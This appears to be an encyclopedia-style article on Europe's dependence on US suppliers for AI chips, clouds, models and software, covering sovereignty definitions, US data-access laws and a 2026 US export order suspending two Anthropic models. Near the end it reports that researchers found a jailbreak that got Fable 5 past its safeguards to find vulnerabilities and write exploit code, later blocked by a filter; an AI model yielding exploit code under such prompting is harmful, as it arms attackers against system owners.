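# European sovereignty over AI infrastructure and open-source tools, and reliance on large US platform companies

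## The layers of an AI system and who supplies them in Europe

European governments, companies and researchers run much of their artificial intelligence (AI) on chips, clouds, models and software that a few large US companies control. Europeans have long argued about whether this matters and what to do about it. The argument is about technological sovereignty, meaning the ability to use, change, replace and keep running a technology without another power's permission. An AI service consists of layers of separate products, each relying on the one below, and Europe's position differs a good deal from layer to layer.

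When a town hall clerk asks an AI assistant to summarise a resident's letter, the request passes down through the layers of the AI stack (application, model, software library, cloud, data centre and chip), and the result comes back up within seconds.

### Following the clerk's request

The clerk sees only the application, typically a text box inside the office software. In most European administrations, that software comes from Microsoft or Google. *European Software and Cyber Dependencies* (Gineikyte-Kanclere, Eggert and Skiotyte, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, found only isolated moves to open-source alternatives such as LibreOffice, an office suite, and Nextcloud, a German tool for file sharing and collaboration. It names one prominent European vendor of business software, Germany's SAP. Dependence can also vary within a single government. An inquiry by the Assemblée nationale,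 the lower house of the French parliament, found that ministries get their specialist applications mainly from French suppliers, while the supporting software depends on three US firms, including Microsoft and Oracle.

The application sends the letter to a model. A large language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, software feeds the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts the parameters each time the model predicts the next fragment badly. When the clerk presses enter, the model uses the fixed parameters to turn the letter into a summary, fragment by fragment. This step is called inference. A company trains a given version once, over weeks or months, on thousands of chips. Inference happens with every request, so a public office that relies on AI needs it every working day and may never train a model.

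OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the main US suppliers of models, and Alibaba and DeepSeek are among the main Chinese ones. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral AI in Paris. *How the EU became a digital colony* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Europeans who used AI chatbots in January 2026 relied on OpenAI's ChatGPT, and that analysts put Mistral's market share at around 2% in September 2025. The ChatGPT figure covers only chatbots that people open themselves, so it is a poor guide to which models are built into the software they use at work.

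The layer between the model and the chip consists of software libraries, packages of reusable code that turn the model's arithmetic into instructions the chip can carry out. Many developers use PyTorch, which Meta started and handed to a foundation in 2022. Google has its own library, JAX. On most machines, these libraries run on top of CUDA, a proprietary toolkit that the US chip designer Nvidia built for its own chips. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) puts the number of open-source contributors in Europe at over 3 million, and a Bulgarian programmer, Georgi Gerganov, started llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. But the Commission notes that the large companies that manage open-source projects and sell proprietary additions are mostly non-European.

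A town hall rarely owns machines suitable for running this software, so it rents them from a cloud provider, either directly or through the maker of the application. The three largest providers, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are known as hyperscalers. SAP and Deutsche Telekom lead the European providers, followed by OVHcloud, Telecom Italia and Orange. In April 2026, Henri d'Agrain told French deputies that AI is a cloud service like any other, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 36* (2026). D'Agrain, who heads Cigref, an association of large French companies and public bodies that buy digital services, was arguing against the idea that Europe could give up on the cloud and concentrate on AI. His analogy is imperfect, since a downloaded model can run on an office's own computers, but it holds for most users, which is why figures about the cloud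 matter so much in a dispute about AI.

The cloud consists of data centres, which are buildings full of servers with a great deal of electricity and cooling. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have over 140 very large ones operating in Europe, according to Mobile Europe's *European cloud providers tread water in growing market*. So the clerk's letter may never leave the continent, even though a US company handles it at every step. Europe also has powerful publicly owned supercomputers. The European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026) ranks three of them, JUPITER in Germany, LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy, among the world's ten most powerful. Governments bought them mainly for research, not for answering office workers' requests all day. Schaefer, citing a December 2025 report by the research organisations RAND and the Centre for Future Generations, puts the EU's share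 of the world's computing infrastructure at 5%.

The bottom layer is the chip. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips in these data centres, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea supply much of the memory. The European Commission says the EU depends strongly on outside suppliers for AI chips. It estimates that EU firms took 8.8% of worldwide revenue along the semiconductor value chain in 2025, against a target of 20% for 2030. Another figure in circulation, around 10%, is the EU's share of chip production. However, the Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on advanced lithography equipment, the machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon, and EU firms are strong in materials and in chips for cars and industry. The European Commission's *Report on the state of the Digital Decade 2023* (2023) put both the US and the EU at up to 75–90% dependence on Asia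 for chip production.

A town hall that wanted European suppliers could already give its clerk an assistant inside Nextcloud and run a Mistral model on a server rented from OVHcloud in France. The application, model, cloud and data centre would then have European suppliers, but the computation would almost certainly still use CUDA and Nvidia chips made in Taiwan.

### "Open" for a library and "open" for a model

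That alternative works only because Mistral lets others download some of its models. People often call such models open source, but a model can be downloadable without being open source.

For software, "open source" has a settled meaning. The Open Source Initiative, a US non-profit, maintains a definition and approves licences that meet it, and the European Commission adopted that definition for its 2026 strategy. Among other criteria, the source code must be available, anyone may create modified versions, and the licence may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of endeavour. PyTorch meets the definition, so a competent IT department can download it, read the code, repair a fault, and keep running its own version whatever Meta decides to do.

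A model is harder to treat the same way because its parameters are computed during training rather than written by a person. An engineer who reads these billions of numbers learns almost nothing about why the model left the resident's parking complaint out of the summary. The closest equivalents of source code are the training data and the code that processed them, but someone who has both still needs the chips to repeat the training.

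The more modest term open-weight model therefore describes a model whose trained parameters others can download and run. A proprietary model is available only through services that its owner runs or authorises. With open weights, a town hall can keep the letter on its own machines, train the model further on its own examples, and continue using it if the developer withdraws the product, because it already has a copy. However, it cannot check what the model learned from, or rebuild it. The model will also gradually become outdated. A software library stays useful for years if somebody patches it, but a model falls behind as better ones appear, and most users have to wait for someone who can afford to train the next one.

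A model with open weights may also have a restrictive licence. When Meta published its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024, anyone could find the files online, but Meta did not license the versions that read images to individuals and companies based in the EU. The open-source definition for software forbids such discrimination. In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative published a definition for AI, which requires the parameters, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Mistral, whose open-weight models the Commission presents as a sovereign alternative to closed systems, does not publish its training data, so those models do not meet the AI definition.

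### What the headline figures count

Four numbers appear in almost every European speech and policy paper on the subject. They measure different things, and some mean something different in the speeches than in their original sources.

The broadest estimate of the EU's reliance on foreign technology is also the weakest. The European Commission wrote in June 2026 that suppliers from outside the EU account for more than 80% of the digital products and services, infrastructure and intellectual property that the EU uses. The figure dates back to at least 2023, when a Commission report applied it to digital products, and more loosely to services, infrastructure and intellectual property, without giving a method or source. It is unclear what total the 80% of intellectual property refers to. The figure also covers all foreign suppliers, including Asian makers of phones and laptops, so it does not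 measure reliance on the United States.

The cloud figures are much firmer. They come from Synergy Research Group, a US market research firm that adds up providers' revenue. Its *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) reports that European providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed at about that level since. Their revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 70%, which leaves about 15% for smaller US and Asian firms. Worldwide, the same three hold 63%, according to TechInsights' *Cloud Market Share Trends*, so Europe relies on them somewhat more than the rest of the world does.

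These shares cover rented computing infrastructure, the platforms on top of it, and private clouds that a provider hosts. They exclude office software sold by subscription and machines that organisations own. Synergy's figures are for Europe, including the United Kingdom, one of the continent's two largest markets, although the Commission and the Parliament's study both write "EU market". The figures also cover every use of the cloud, including AI, which is growing very fast. No comparable series exists for AI alone.

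Gineikyte-Kanclere and colleagues take their 13% figure for the European share from an older release by the same firm, so it does not show a further fall from 15%. That release, Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers Continue to Grow but Still Lose Market Share* (2022), reported a drop from 27% in early 2017 to 13% in mid-2022. The newer release puts both ends of the series two points higher, probably because the firm revised its data or switched from quarters to full years. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität*, repeated the 13% from the Parliament's study in November 2026, but 15% is the better figure for now.

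The European Commission states that the EU spends €264 billion a year "mostly on US proprietary IT products and services". The figure comes from *La Dépendance technologique aux softwares & cloud services américains* (2025), a study by the French economics consultancy Asterès, commissioned by Cigref. In the study, €264 billion is the estimated value that EU purchases of US cloud services and software generate in the United States, not the EU's total spending. Asterès interviewed the heads of IT at six large French companies, which spent about 2.2% of turnover on cloud and software. It assumed half that rate for small firms, arrived at €66 billion for France, and used France's share of the EU economy to estimate EU spending at roughly €400 billion. The six companies spent 83% of their cloud and software budgets with US suppliers, and applying that share to the EU total gives about €330 billion.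 Asterès then assumed that 80% of the value of those purchases arises in the United States rather than in European subsidiaries, which gives €264 billion.

The result is therefore neither the EU's total spending nor the amount that Europeans pay US firms. It leaves out governments and households, and Asterès did not separate proprietary products from open-source ones. Even the client has confused the figure. D'Agrain told the deputies that companies spend €264 billion with US firms, and then applied the 80% a second time. Asterès itself calls that last step the least certain. As a check, it compared its €400 billion with outside estimates of the European market, which run from €300 billion to €550 billion. Applying the same percentages to that range gives about €200 billion to €365 billion. The order of magnitude seems sound, but the figure is not reliable to three digits.

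Six interviews are a thin basis, but nobody has done much better because official statistics obscure these purchases. When a French company buys from a US cloud provider, the seller is usually a subsidiary in Ireland or another EU country, so the statistics record a sale within Europe. The profit goes to the United States later, mixed with other investment income. In the official figures, the EU exported $413 billion of computer services in 2022 and the United States only $47 billion. D'Agrain called the absence of reliable data the study's first conclusion, ahead of the €264 billion figure.

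The estimate is also becoming outdated. A second Asterès study for Cigref surveyed 54 heads of IT and found that cloud and software costs had risen by 8.7% a year over three years, with increases of up to 51% at contract renewal, according to CIO Platform Nederland's *Rapidly rising cloud and software costs weigh on the European economy* (2026). Cigref represents customers who are unhappy about their bills, which may have influenced both studies.

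These numbers don't settle what Europeans should do. A 15% share could be a reason for Europe to build its own clouds, models and libraries until they match the American ones, or to build on what US firms release openly and spend its money elsewhere. The numbers also don't settle which public tasks should never depend on a commercial offer. Handling hospital records might be one such task, while summarising a letter about parking may not be. The EU's member states and Parliament are still negotiating the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would sort cloud services for public use by how sovereign they are. It is also unclear how projects that belong to no company, such as shared software libraries, public datasets and openly built models, can stay independent when so much of their money, staff and computing time comes from the firms they are supposed to be an alternative to.

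## What it means to be sovereign over a technology

Whether a town hall with a European assistant, model and cloud but Nvidia chips is sovereign depends on the definition, and Europeans use several.

So far, the term "sovereignty" has changed the reasons officials give more than the software they choose. *Searching for European Alternatives* (Sarkar, 2026) collects 22 decisions by European public bodies between 2005 and 2025 to move away from market-leading software. Officials cited digital sovereignty for only one of the 15 decisions before 2020, Barcelona's 2016 digital plan. For nearly all the others, they cited cost or lock-in (the money, time and function lost in changing supplier). From 2020 on, they cited sovereignty for six of seven. Yet Denmark's digital ministry, which moved to LibreOffice in 2025 for the sake of sovereignty, chose the same program as a group of Copenhagen hospitals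 that wanted to save money in 2011. Sarkar chose prominent cases, so the counts are only a rough guide.

### Making a technology or having reliable access to it

In June 2026 the European Commission defined technological sovereignty as Europe's ability to "develop, control and scale" the critical technologies, infrastructure, services and data behind its economy, security and society, while reducing strategic dependencies and resisting foreign interference. It set four requirements. Europe should build up its own industry at each step of the supply chain, "progressing towards a full European technology stack". It should also buy from more suppliers, including trusted partners abroad, control critical data and the infrastructure that holds it, and lead in setting technical standards. The Commission said this does not mean isolation, protectionism or decoupling. But a full European stack and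 a wide choice of foreign suppliers compete for the same money, and the definition does not rank them.

The Commission's definition refers to *Open but Not Powerless* (2025), a brief from the Commission's own science service, the Joint Research Centre, that sets a more modest goal for production. The brief describes digital sovereignty as the capacity to act independently while staying open and connected to global networks, and calls complete self-sufficiency in chips unrealistic. It also treats people's skills, rights and trust as a separate layer of sovereignty, which the Commission's four requirements do not.

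Many researchers require even less domestic production. König, in *Vehicles of Sovereignty*, highlights a 2020 definition by Germany's Fraunhofer institute, under which a state or group of states can either develop critical technologies or "source them from other economic areas without one-sided structural dependency". Edler (2024) argues in *Technology Sovereignty of the EU* that, by this standard, the EU could be sovereign over a technology it does not make, provided several reliable countries make it and could replace one another as suppliers. Europe could also lead the world in a technology and still lack sovereignty over it if a vital component comes from a country that might withhold it. Edler adds that Europeans must be able to use the technology in line with their own values, which having several suppliers does not guarantee.

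This approach, often called managed interdependence, starts from the fact that no country is self-sufficient. US chip designers need Asian factories, and those factories need foreign equipment and materials. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications for Human Rights in the European Union* (2026, hereafter *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*) calls this "asymmetric interdependence" because some of these dependencies give far more leverage than others. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) think small and middle powers can realistically control how they run models, where they deploy them and what happens to the data, but cannot train the most capable models at the leaders' pace. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that for countries behind the technological frontier, adopting AI quickly can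 matter more than being sovereign over it.

The definitions differ most on chips. If sovereignty requires a full European stack, Europe has to build an alternative to Nvidia, but under Edler's definition a second and third reliable foreign supplier would be enough.

### A sovereignty index

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, turn managed interdependence into a formula. Both work for the consultancy Accenture, though they write in a personal capacity. They score a country from 0 to 1 on data (D), computing infrastructure (C), control over models (M) and norms (N), meaning how well its AI reflects local languages, values and priorities. The sovereignty index is a weighted sum:

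S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and each government sets them according to its priorities. A hypothetical country that scores 0.6 on data, 0.2 on computing, 0.3 on models and 0.9 on norms has an index of 0.50 if the weights are equal. If its government instead gives computing a weight of 0.5, models 0.3, and data and norms 0.1 each, the index falls to 0.34, even though the scores are the same.

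Spending raises each score with diminishing returns. If the first billion euros lifts the data score from 0 to 0.5, the second lifts it to 0.75. The model score also gets a bonus proportional to D × C, because data and the chips to process it are each of little use for building models without the other. Singh and Sengupta advise spending on each area until the next euro would buy the same gain in sovereignty in all four.

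Openness (O) is a separate term outside the index. It runs from 0, for a country that cuts itself off, to 1, for one that takes full part in foreign research, clouds and models. The government then tries to maximise overall welfare:

W = αS + (1 − α)G(O) − λP(O)

Here α is the weight on sovereignty relative to openness, and λ is the government's sensitivity to risk. G(O) = g ln(1 + kO) is the benefit of openness, which grows more slowly as openness increases, and P(O) = pO is the exposure it brings, which grows steadily. The best level of openness is (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k, or the nearer of 0 and 1 if that falls outside the range. Singh and Sengupta conclude that complete isolation and complete openness are rarely best, but for many parameter values the formula gives exactly 0 or 1, and they do not estimate the parameters. They apply the model to India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates,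 describing strengths and gaps in words instead of calculating scores.

The index leaves out much of what worries Europeans. The computing score depends on how much a country spends and how effectively, so a government could push it close to 1 by buying Nvidia chips. Because the index is a weighted sum, excellent norms can make up for missing chips, whereas a real AI service stops when any essential layer fails. The index also has no term for foreign law, repairs or the cost of leaving a supplier, although Singh and Sengupta discuss updates and exit clauses and suggest counting exit costs in a separate checklist. Tran (2026) reviews 72 works in *Who Can Change Course?* and objects to any single score because it hides whether citizens, firms or public institutions gain control.

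### Five questions behind the word

Tran's title suggests a more practical question: who can change course when something goes wrong? For a public body that uses AI, the answer depends on where its data is stored, whose law applies, who owns the supplier, who can operate and repair the system, and whether the body can leave that supplier.

The location of the data is the easiest criterion to check but the least decisive, because US and Chinese laws can compel companies from those countries to hand over data wherever they store it. Ownership is a better but imperfect guide to whose law applies. *Deconstructing and achieving digital sovereignty for Europe* (2026), by the law firm Clifford Chance, points out that a European company with operations in the United States can also receive an order under the CLOUD Act, the 2018 US law on access to data held abroad.

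Operating and repairing a system takes skilled staff, spare parts and access to the code. Legal powers cannot replace these, and Tran notes that regulators may have strong powers but too few qualified people to use them. Leaving a supplier is often harder than it looks. The tasks Tran lists for leaving an essential cloud service include rewriting applications for a different interface, moving large datasets, replacing the login and monitoring services, rebuilding any adapted models and retraining staff. A state can have full legal authority over such a service but be unable to move it without an interruption.

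These questions also help distinguish sovereignty from self-sufficiency and data protection. Self-sufficiency means making everything at home, but a ministry locked into a European vendor's closed software is no freer to leave than one locked into Microsoft's. Data protection law limits what anyone may do with personal data. Whether a firm complies does not depend on whether it is European or American, and the law does not help a railway whose provider switches off the timetable system.

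Security means keeping intruders out, and large foreign providers may be better at it. Clifford Chance cites Microsoft's tens of thousands of security and resilience engineers, who are hard to match across many small systems. But those engineers cannot protect a customer from a lawful order to Microsoft. Industrial policy supports local firms to promote growth and jobs. It can create alternatives to switch to, but Edler warns that many analyses of technology sovereignty end up measuring competitiveness instead.

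### Four constructed cases

The cases below are invented. The European cloud and the start-up have no US operations. The customer in each case is a European public body, which in the hospital's case is the hospital itself.

| Case | Where is the data? | Whose law applies? | Who owns the supplier? | Who can operate and repair the system? | Can the customer leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-owned data centre in Frankfurt | Germany | German and EU law, plus US law through the owner | A US company | The US company, even if its local staff are German | With difficulty, if the customer relies on the provider's own interfaces |
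| European cloud running Nvidia chips | In the EU | National and EU law; US export rules can restrict new chips | A European company | The cloud's staff, but they need Nvidia for CUDA fixes and new chips | Fairly easily to another cloud with Nvidia chips, much less easily to other chips |
| Hospital running a downloaded US model on its own servers | In the hospital | National and EU law, plus the terms of the model's licence | The hospital owns the servers; a US company developed the model | The hospital, if it has the staff; it can adapt the model but not rebuild it | Yes, to another open-weight model, after testing it |
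| European start-up with mostly US investors | Wherever the start-up rents servers | National and EU law, plus US law if it rents from a US cloud or expands there | Mostly US investors | The start-up's own engineers | Depends on the contract and on whether the customer can take its data and model along |

The customer of the Frankfurt data centre has the least control, despite the centre's European location. The hospital is in a stronger position even though it uses a US model. With its own copy, it could have kept using the model in June 2026, when a US export order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models partly as a hedge against such orders, though they consider this hedge "more politically exposed than is commonly assumed".

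The European cloud does well for its customers on location, law and ownership, but it depends on Nvidia for its chips. An export ban would first affect expansion and repairs, since chips already installed would keep working. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper from the universities of Oxford and Aalto, distinguishes between computing capacity on a country's territory, the nationality of the data centre's owner and the nationality of the chip vendor. By these criteria, the Frankfurt data centre is European only in its territory, while the European cloud is European in both territory and ownership but not in its chips. The criteria do not cover repairs or exit, so they would miss much of what distinguishes the hospital.

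The start-up is the hardest case. Nothing changes for its customers when US investors buy in, but those investors could later sell the company to a US firm or move its headquarters, which would change the law that applies. That risk supports the ownership standards in the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which vary with how sensitive the infrastructure is, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*. Still, ownership and location matter mainly as signs of what might happen. If it does happen, whether a customer can keep its service running depends on which law applies, whether the customer can repair the technology and whether it can leave the provider.

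### Objections to sovereignty as a goal

Some critics see sovereignty as disguised protectionism. Sarkar cites Farrand and Carrapico, who find "regulatory mercantilism" in EU policies that favour domestic companies and present foreign ones as threats, and Mueller, who fears that applying sovereignty to the internet will break it up. Edler supports the goal but concedes that sovereignty policies can distort markets, reward lobbying over performance and split the world into blocs with incompatible standards. He also cites Lee and colleagues, who compared eight countries and the EU and found that governments draw up very similar lists of critical technologies. If they all back the same ones, other technologies may be neglected.

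The Commission's assurance that it remains open to partners is hard to reconcile with its aim of a full European stack. *Technology sovereignty as an emerging frame for innovation policy* (Edler, Blind and colleagues, 2023) offers a better answer to the charge of protectionism, taking a position between a naive globalism that neglects the risks of relying on others and a near autarky that disregards the cost of duplicating everything. On that basis, a rule is protectionist if it excludes a reliable Canadian or Japanese supplier merely for being foreign, but not if it excludes any supplier that an outside power could order to stop supplying Europe.

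Clifford Chance proposes asking which controls a customer has instead of which country a product comes from. That suits the large US providers, and it is more convincing for some controls than for others. If only the customer holds the encryption key, the provider cannot read the stored data, even under a court order. But a provider that promises to fight an order in court may lose, and a provider can switch off a service even when the customer holds the key.

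Another criticism is that sovereignty serves states more than citizens. Mügge (2024), in *What is the point of AI made in Europe?*, contrasts jurisdictional sovereignty, in which European authorities and companies stand together against the US and China, with citizen sovereignty, in which authorities protect people against large tech companies. He found that the Commission's AI strategy documents from 2018 to 2021 leaned strongly towards the jurisdictional kind. They present AI as a race and contain little criticism of corporate motives or discussion of people outside Europe. Silva (2026), in *Why "Made in Europe" Won't Fix AI's Deeper Problems*, also criticises the Commission's drive to put AI everywhere, which she expects to do significant harm to workers, public budgets and the environment.

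Governments have since broadened their language. The member states' *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* of 2025 includes the ability of individuals, businesses and institutions to act independently in the digital world. The new wording alone proves little, and the Joint Research Centre itself warns that sovereignty could become "a project about people rather than for them". A stronger reply to Mügge is that citizens' rights depend partly on control over supply, since a regulator has little leverage over a service the state cannot do without. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* therefore describes public-interest computing as both "rights-enabling" and industrial policy. But Mügge's objection still holds, because even a government with complete control over a model that detects benefit fraud can use it unfairly.

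Companies have also turned sovereignty into a product. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) analyses Nvidia's blog posts on the subject from 2019 to 2025, along with material from cloud and model companies. Nvidia defines sovereign AI as a nation's capability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks, but the definition does not mention whose chips the infrastructure contains. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that every country needs sovereign AI, and the company is working with more than ten countries, including Denmark and Switzerland.

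Companies that sell "sovereign" cloud services benefit from the word's ambiguity. Yew and colleagues distinguish four meanings of sovereignty: control over what crosses a state's borders, effective authority at home, the exclusion of outside powers, and recognition by other states. A US company that offers to keep data in the EU provides some control over what crosses the border. This does not exclude the US government, because the company is still bound by US law, but a customer who buys a "sovereign" cloud may believe that it does.

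Yew and colleagues compare these offers with the conduct of Western oil companies in the Middle East. Aramco, then a US company, called its business in Saudi Arabia the "Arabian-American Partnership" and hired historians and political scientists to present it as national progress. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company answered disputes over royalties with complicated formulas, which kept larger questions of control out of the negotiations. Countries that later nationalised their oil still needed foreign experts, because their own people had mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' machinery while research and engineering stayed abroad. Yew and colleagues see similar risks in AI. Nvidia, for example, has trained over 100,000 developers in India. Its NeMo tools for building models are open source, but using them in production requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip per year,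 or $4.5 million a year for a data centre with 1,000 chips.

Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between AI and oil companies is imperfect. Oil companies paid for access to something in the ground, whereas AI companies sell something that, at least by their own account, any country can develop. This difference favours the buyers, because an oil concession gave one company exclusive rights to a territory, while a government that buys Nvidia chips owns them and can run other firms' models on them. Yew and colleagues also studied mainly what the companies say, which is weak evidence of what customers get. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a survey of products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, found that they offer more domestic control over computing, data and the local use of models, but often change the form of customers'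 dependence rather than end it.

As a remedy, Yew and colleagues suggest measuring how much technology a supplier passes on. Aramco, now Saudi-owned, scores its suppliers on local training, research and salaries. A similar score for AI would have to separate skills that work with any supplier's products from those that work with only one. A course on PyTorch would count for more than a course on CUDA, because its graduates could more easily switch to another company's chips.

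## How dependence becomes leverage

A European office can depend on a US supplier for decades without harm. Harm can come when a US authority compels the supplier to hand over data, when a government order stops the service, or when the supplier or its government uses the customer's dependence to get higher prices, trade concessions or softer rules. The legal powers over data are well documented, while interruptions have been few and disputed. Bargaining pressure is the hardest to prove because most of it happens in private.

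### Compelled access to data

The CLOUD Act, one of the two US laws that matter most, is used in criminal investigations. It grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. A US judge issued a warrant for the emails in 2013, and Microsoft refused to comply. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016 because the 1986 law behind the warrant did not apply abroad. Congress amended that law through the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court.

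To read someone's emails or files, an investigator needs a warrant, which requires persuading a US judge that they probably contain evidence of a crime. For less sensitive data, such as a customer's name, a subpoena can be enough. The investigator serves the warrant on the provider rather than the customer, and a court can forbid the provider to tell the customer. The provider must produce whatever is in its "possession, custody, or control", meaning any data it can obtain, wherever the server is.

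A provider can object that the order would break foreign law, but the CLOUD Act's procedure for such objections covers only countries that have an agreement with the United States, such as the United Kingdom. The EU opened talks on an agreement in 2019. Without one, a provider has to rely on a US judge's general discretion to respect foreign law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court order alone is not a sufficient reason to send personal data abroad, so the provider may have to break one law to obey the other.

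Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US intelligence agencies obtain communications from providers without a warrant for each target. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify broad categories of foreign intelligence that the agencies may collect. A special court reviews these certifications and the rules for choosing targets and handling data, but not the individual targets. Analysts can target any non-American outside the United States whose communications they expect to contain such intelligence, which could well include a European trade official who isn't suspected of anything. They send the provider an identifier, such as an email address, and the provider secretly hands over the matching communications.

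AI services increase the amount of data that investigators can obtain. Encryption with a key that only the customer holds protects stored files, but to summarise a letter, a model normally needs the text in readable form on the provider's machines. Providers may also keep requests afterwards. Anthropic required customer data to be kept for 30 days for its Fable 5 model so that it could detect misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This is a sensible precaution against hackers, but an investigator can demand whatever the company has kept.

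On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement asked Microsoft France whether it could guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without the French authorities' agreement. Anton Carniaux, the company's director of public and legal affairs, answered under oath that he could not guarantee it, but that it had never happened. Campaigners for European clouds have quoted the first half of that answer ever since. In it, Carniaux was accurately describing US law, not admitting that Microsoft had handed over data. The second half is reassuring but hard for outsiders to check, because US orders for data can be secret.

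European courts have not treated these powers as a reason to stop using US services altogether. The EU's Court of Justice struck down a data-transfer agreement in 2020, largely because of section 702. The US government then added safeguards, and the Commission approved transfers again in 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged that approval, lost in the EU's General Court in September 2025, and appealed.

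### The prosecutor's email account

In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The court had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. Such sanctions generally forbid US companies to provide services to the person named. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider, according to JusticeInfo. In *Criminal Court*, the German news site heise online described the court as virtually paralysed.

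Microsoft (2025) gave a narrower version of events in a statement to Danish media. It said it had been in touch with the court since February, "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and had never stopped serving the court itself. These versions are compatible, since the official lost his account but the court kept its service. Many retellings are therefore wrong to say that Microsoft switched off the court.

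It is less clear who disconnected Khan. Hugh Milward of Microsoft testified at a British parliamentary hearing in February 2026, recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Microsoft later apologised for an inaccuracy in what the committee had heard about its dealings with the court, and asked for a correction. According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, the company maintains that the court made the decisions about user access. If so, the court removed its own prosecutor's account while its supplier was under pressure from US sanctions. Microsoft would not have acted alone, but the sanctions would still have affected email at an institution based in Europe. In October 2025, the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source suite.

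### The June 2026 export order

The second interruption affected far more people. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to invited organisations for finding and repairing weaknesses in their own systems.

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including US citizens. Its older models stayed online.

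The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations. These let the Commerce Department require a licence to export controlled goods or technology, and they count releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The department can impose the requirement immediately with a letter to a single company. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

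The legal basis for export controls is weakest for remote use. When someone in Lyon asks Fable a question, they receive an answer, but the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Controls on the weights alone would therefore have shut out some of Anthropic's engineers but none of its ordinary customers. US export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of online software, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access. Rozenshtein sees a possible way around this, because an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack might itself count as controlled technology. But to ban every answer on that ground, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous ones.

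Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit code.

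Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but there is some support for it. *The Anthropic episode*, an opinion piece by Christakis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading. If the tests were right, the order kept very little from attackers, who could get the same help elsewhere.

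Allied governments had to negotiate with Washington rather than Anthropic. The EU held talks with the White House, and the British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that Anthropic offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, after a meeting on 29 May, but an ENISA official confirmed that the agency had no active access. In early June the two sides were still working out how ENISA could use the model securely, according to Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The order therefore interrupted a negotiation, although The Next Web's article lists ENISA among the bodies that lost access.

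The US government restored access in stages, starting with American organizations. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. The company promised the US government expanded early access to its most advanced future models for testing.

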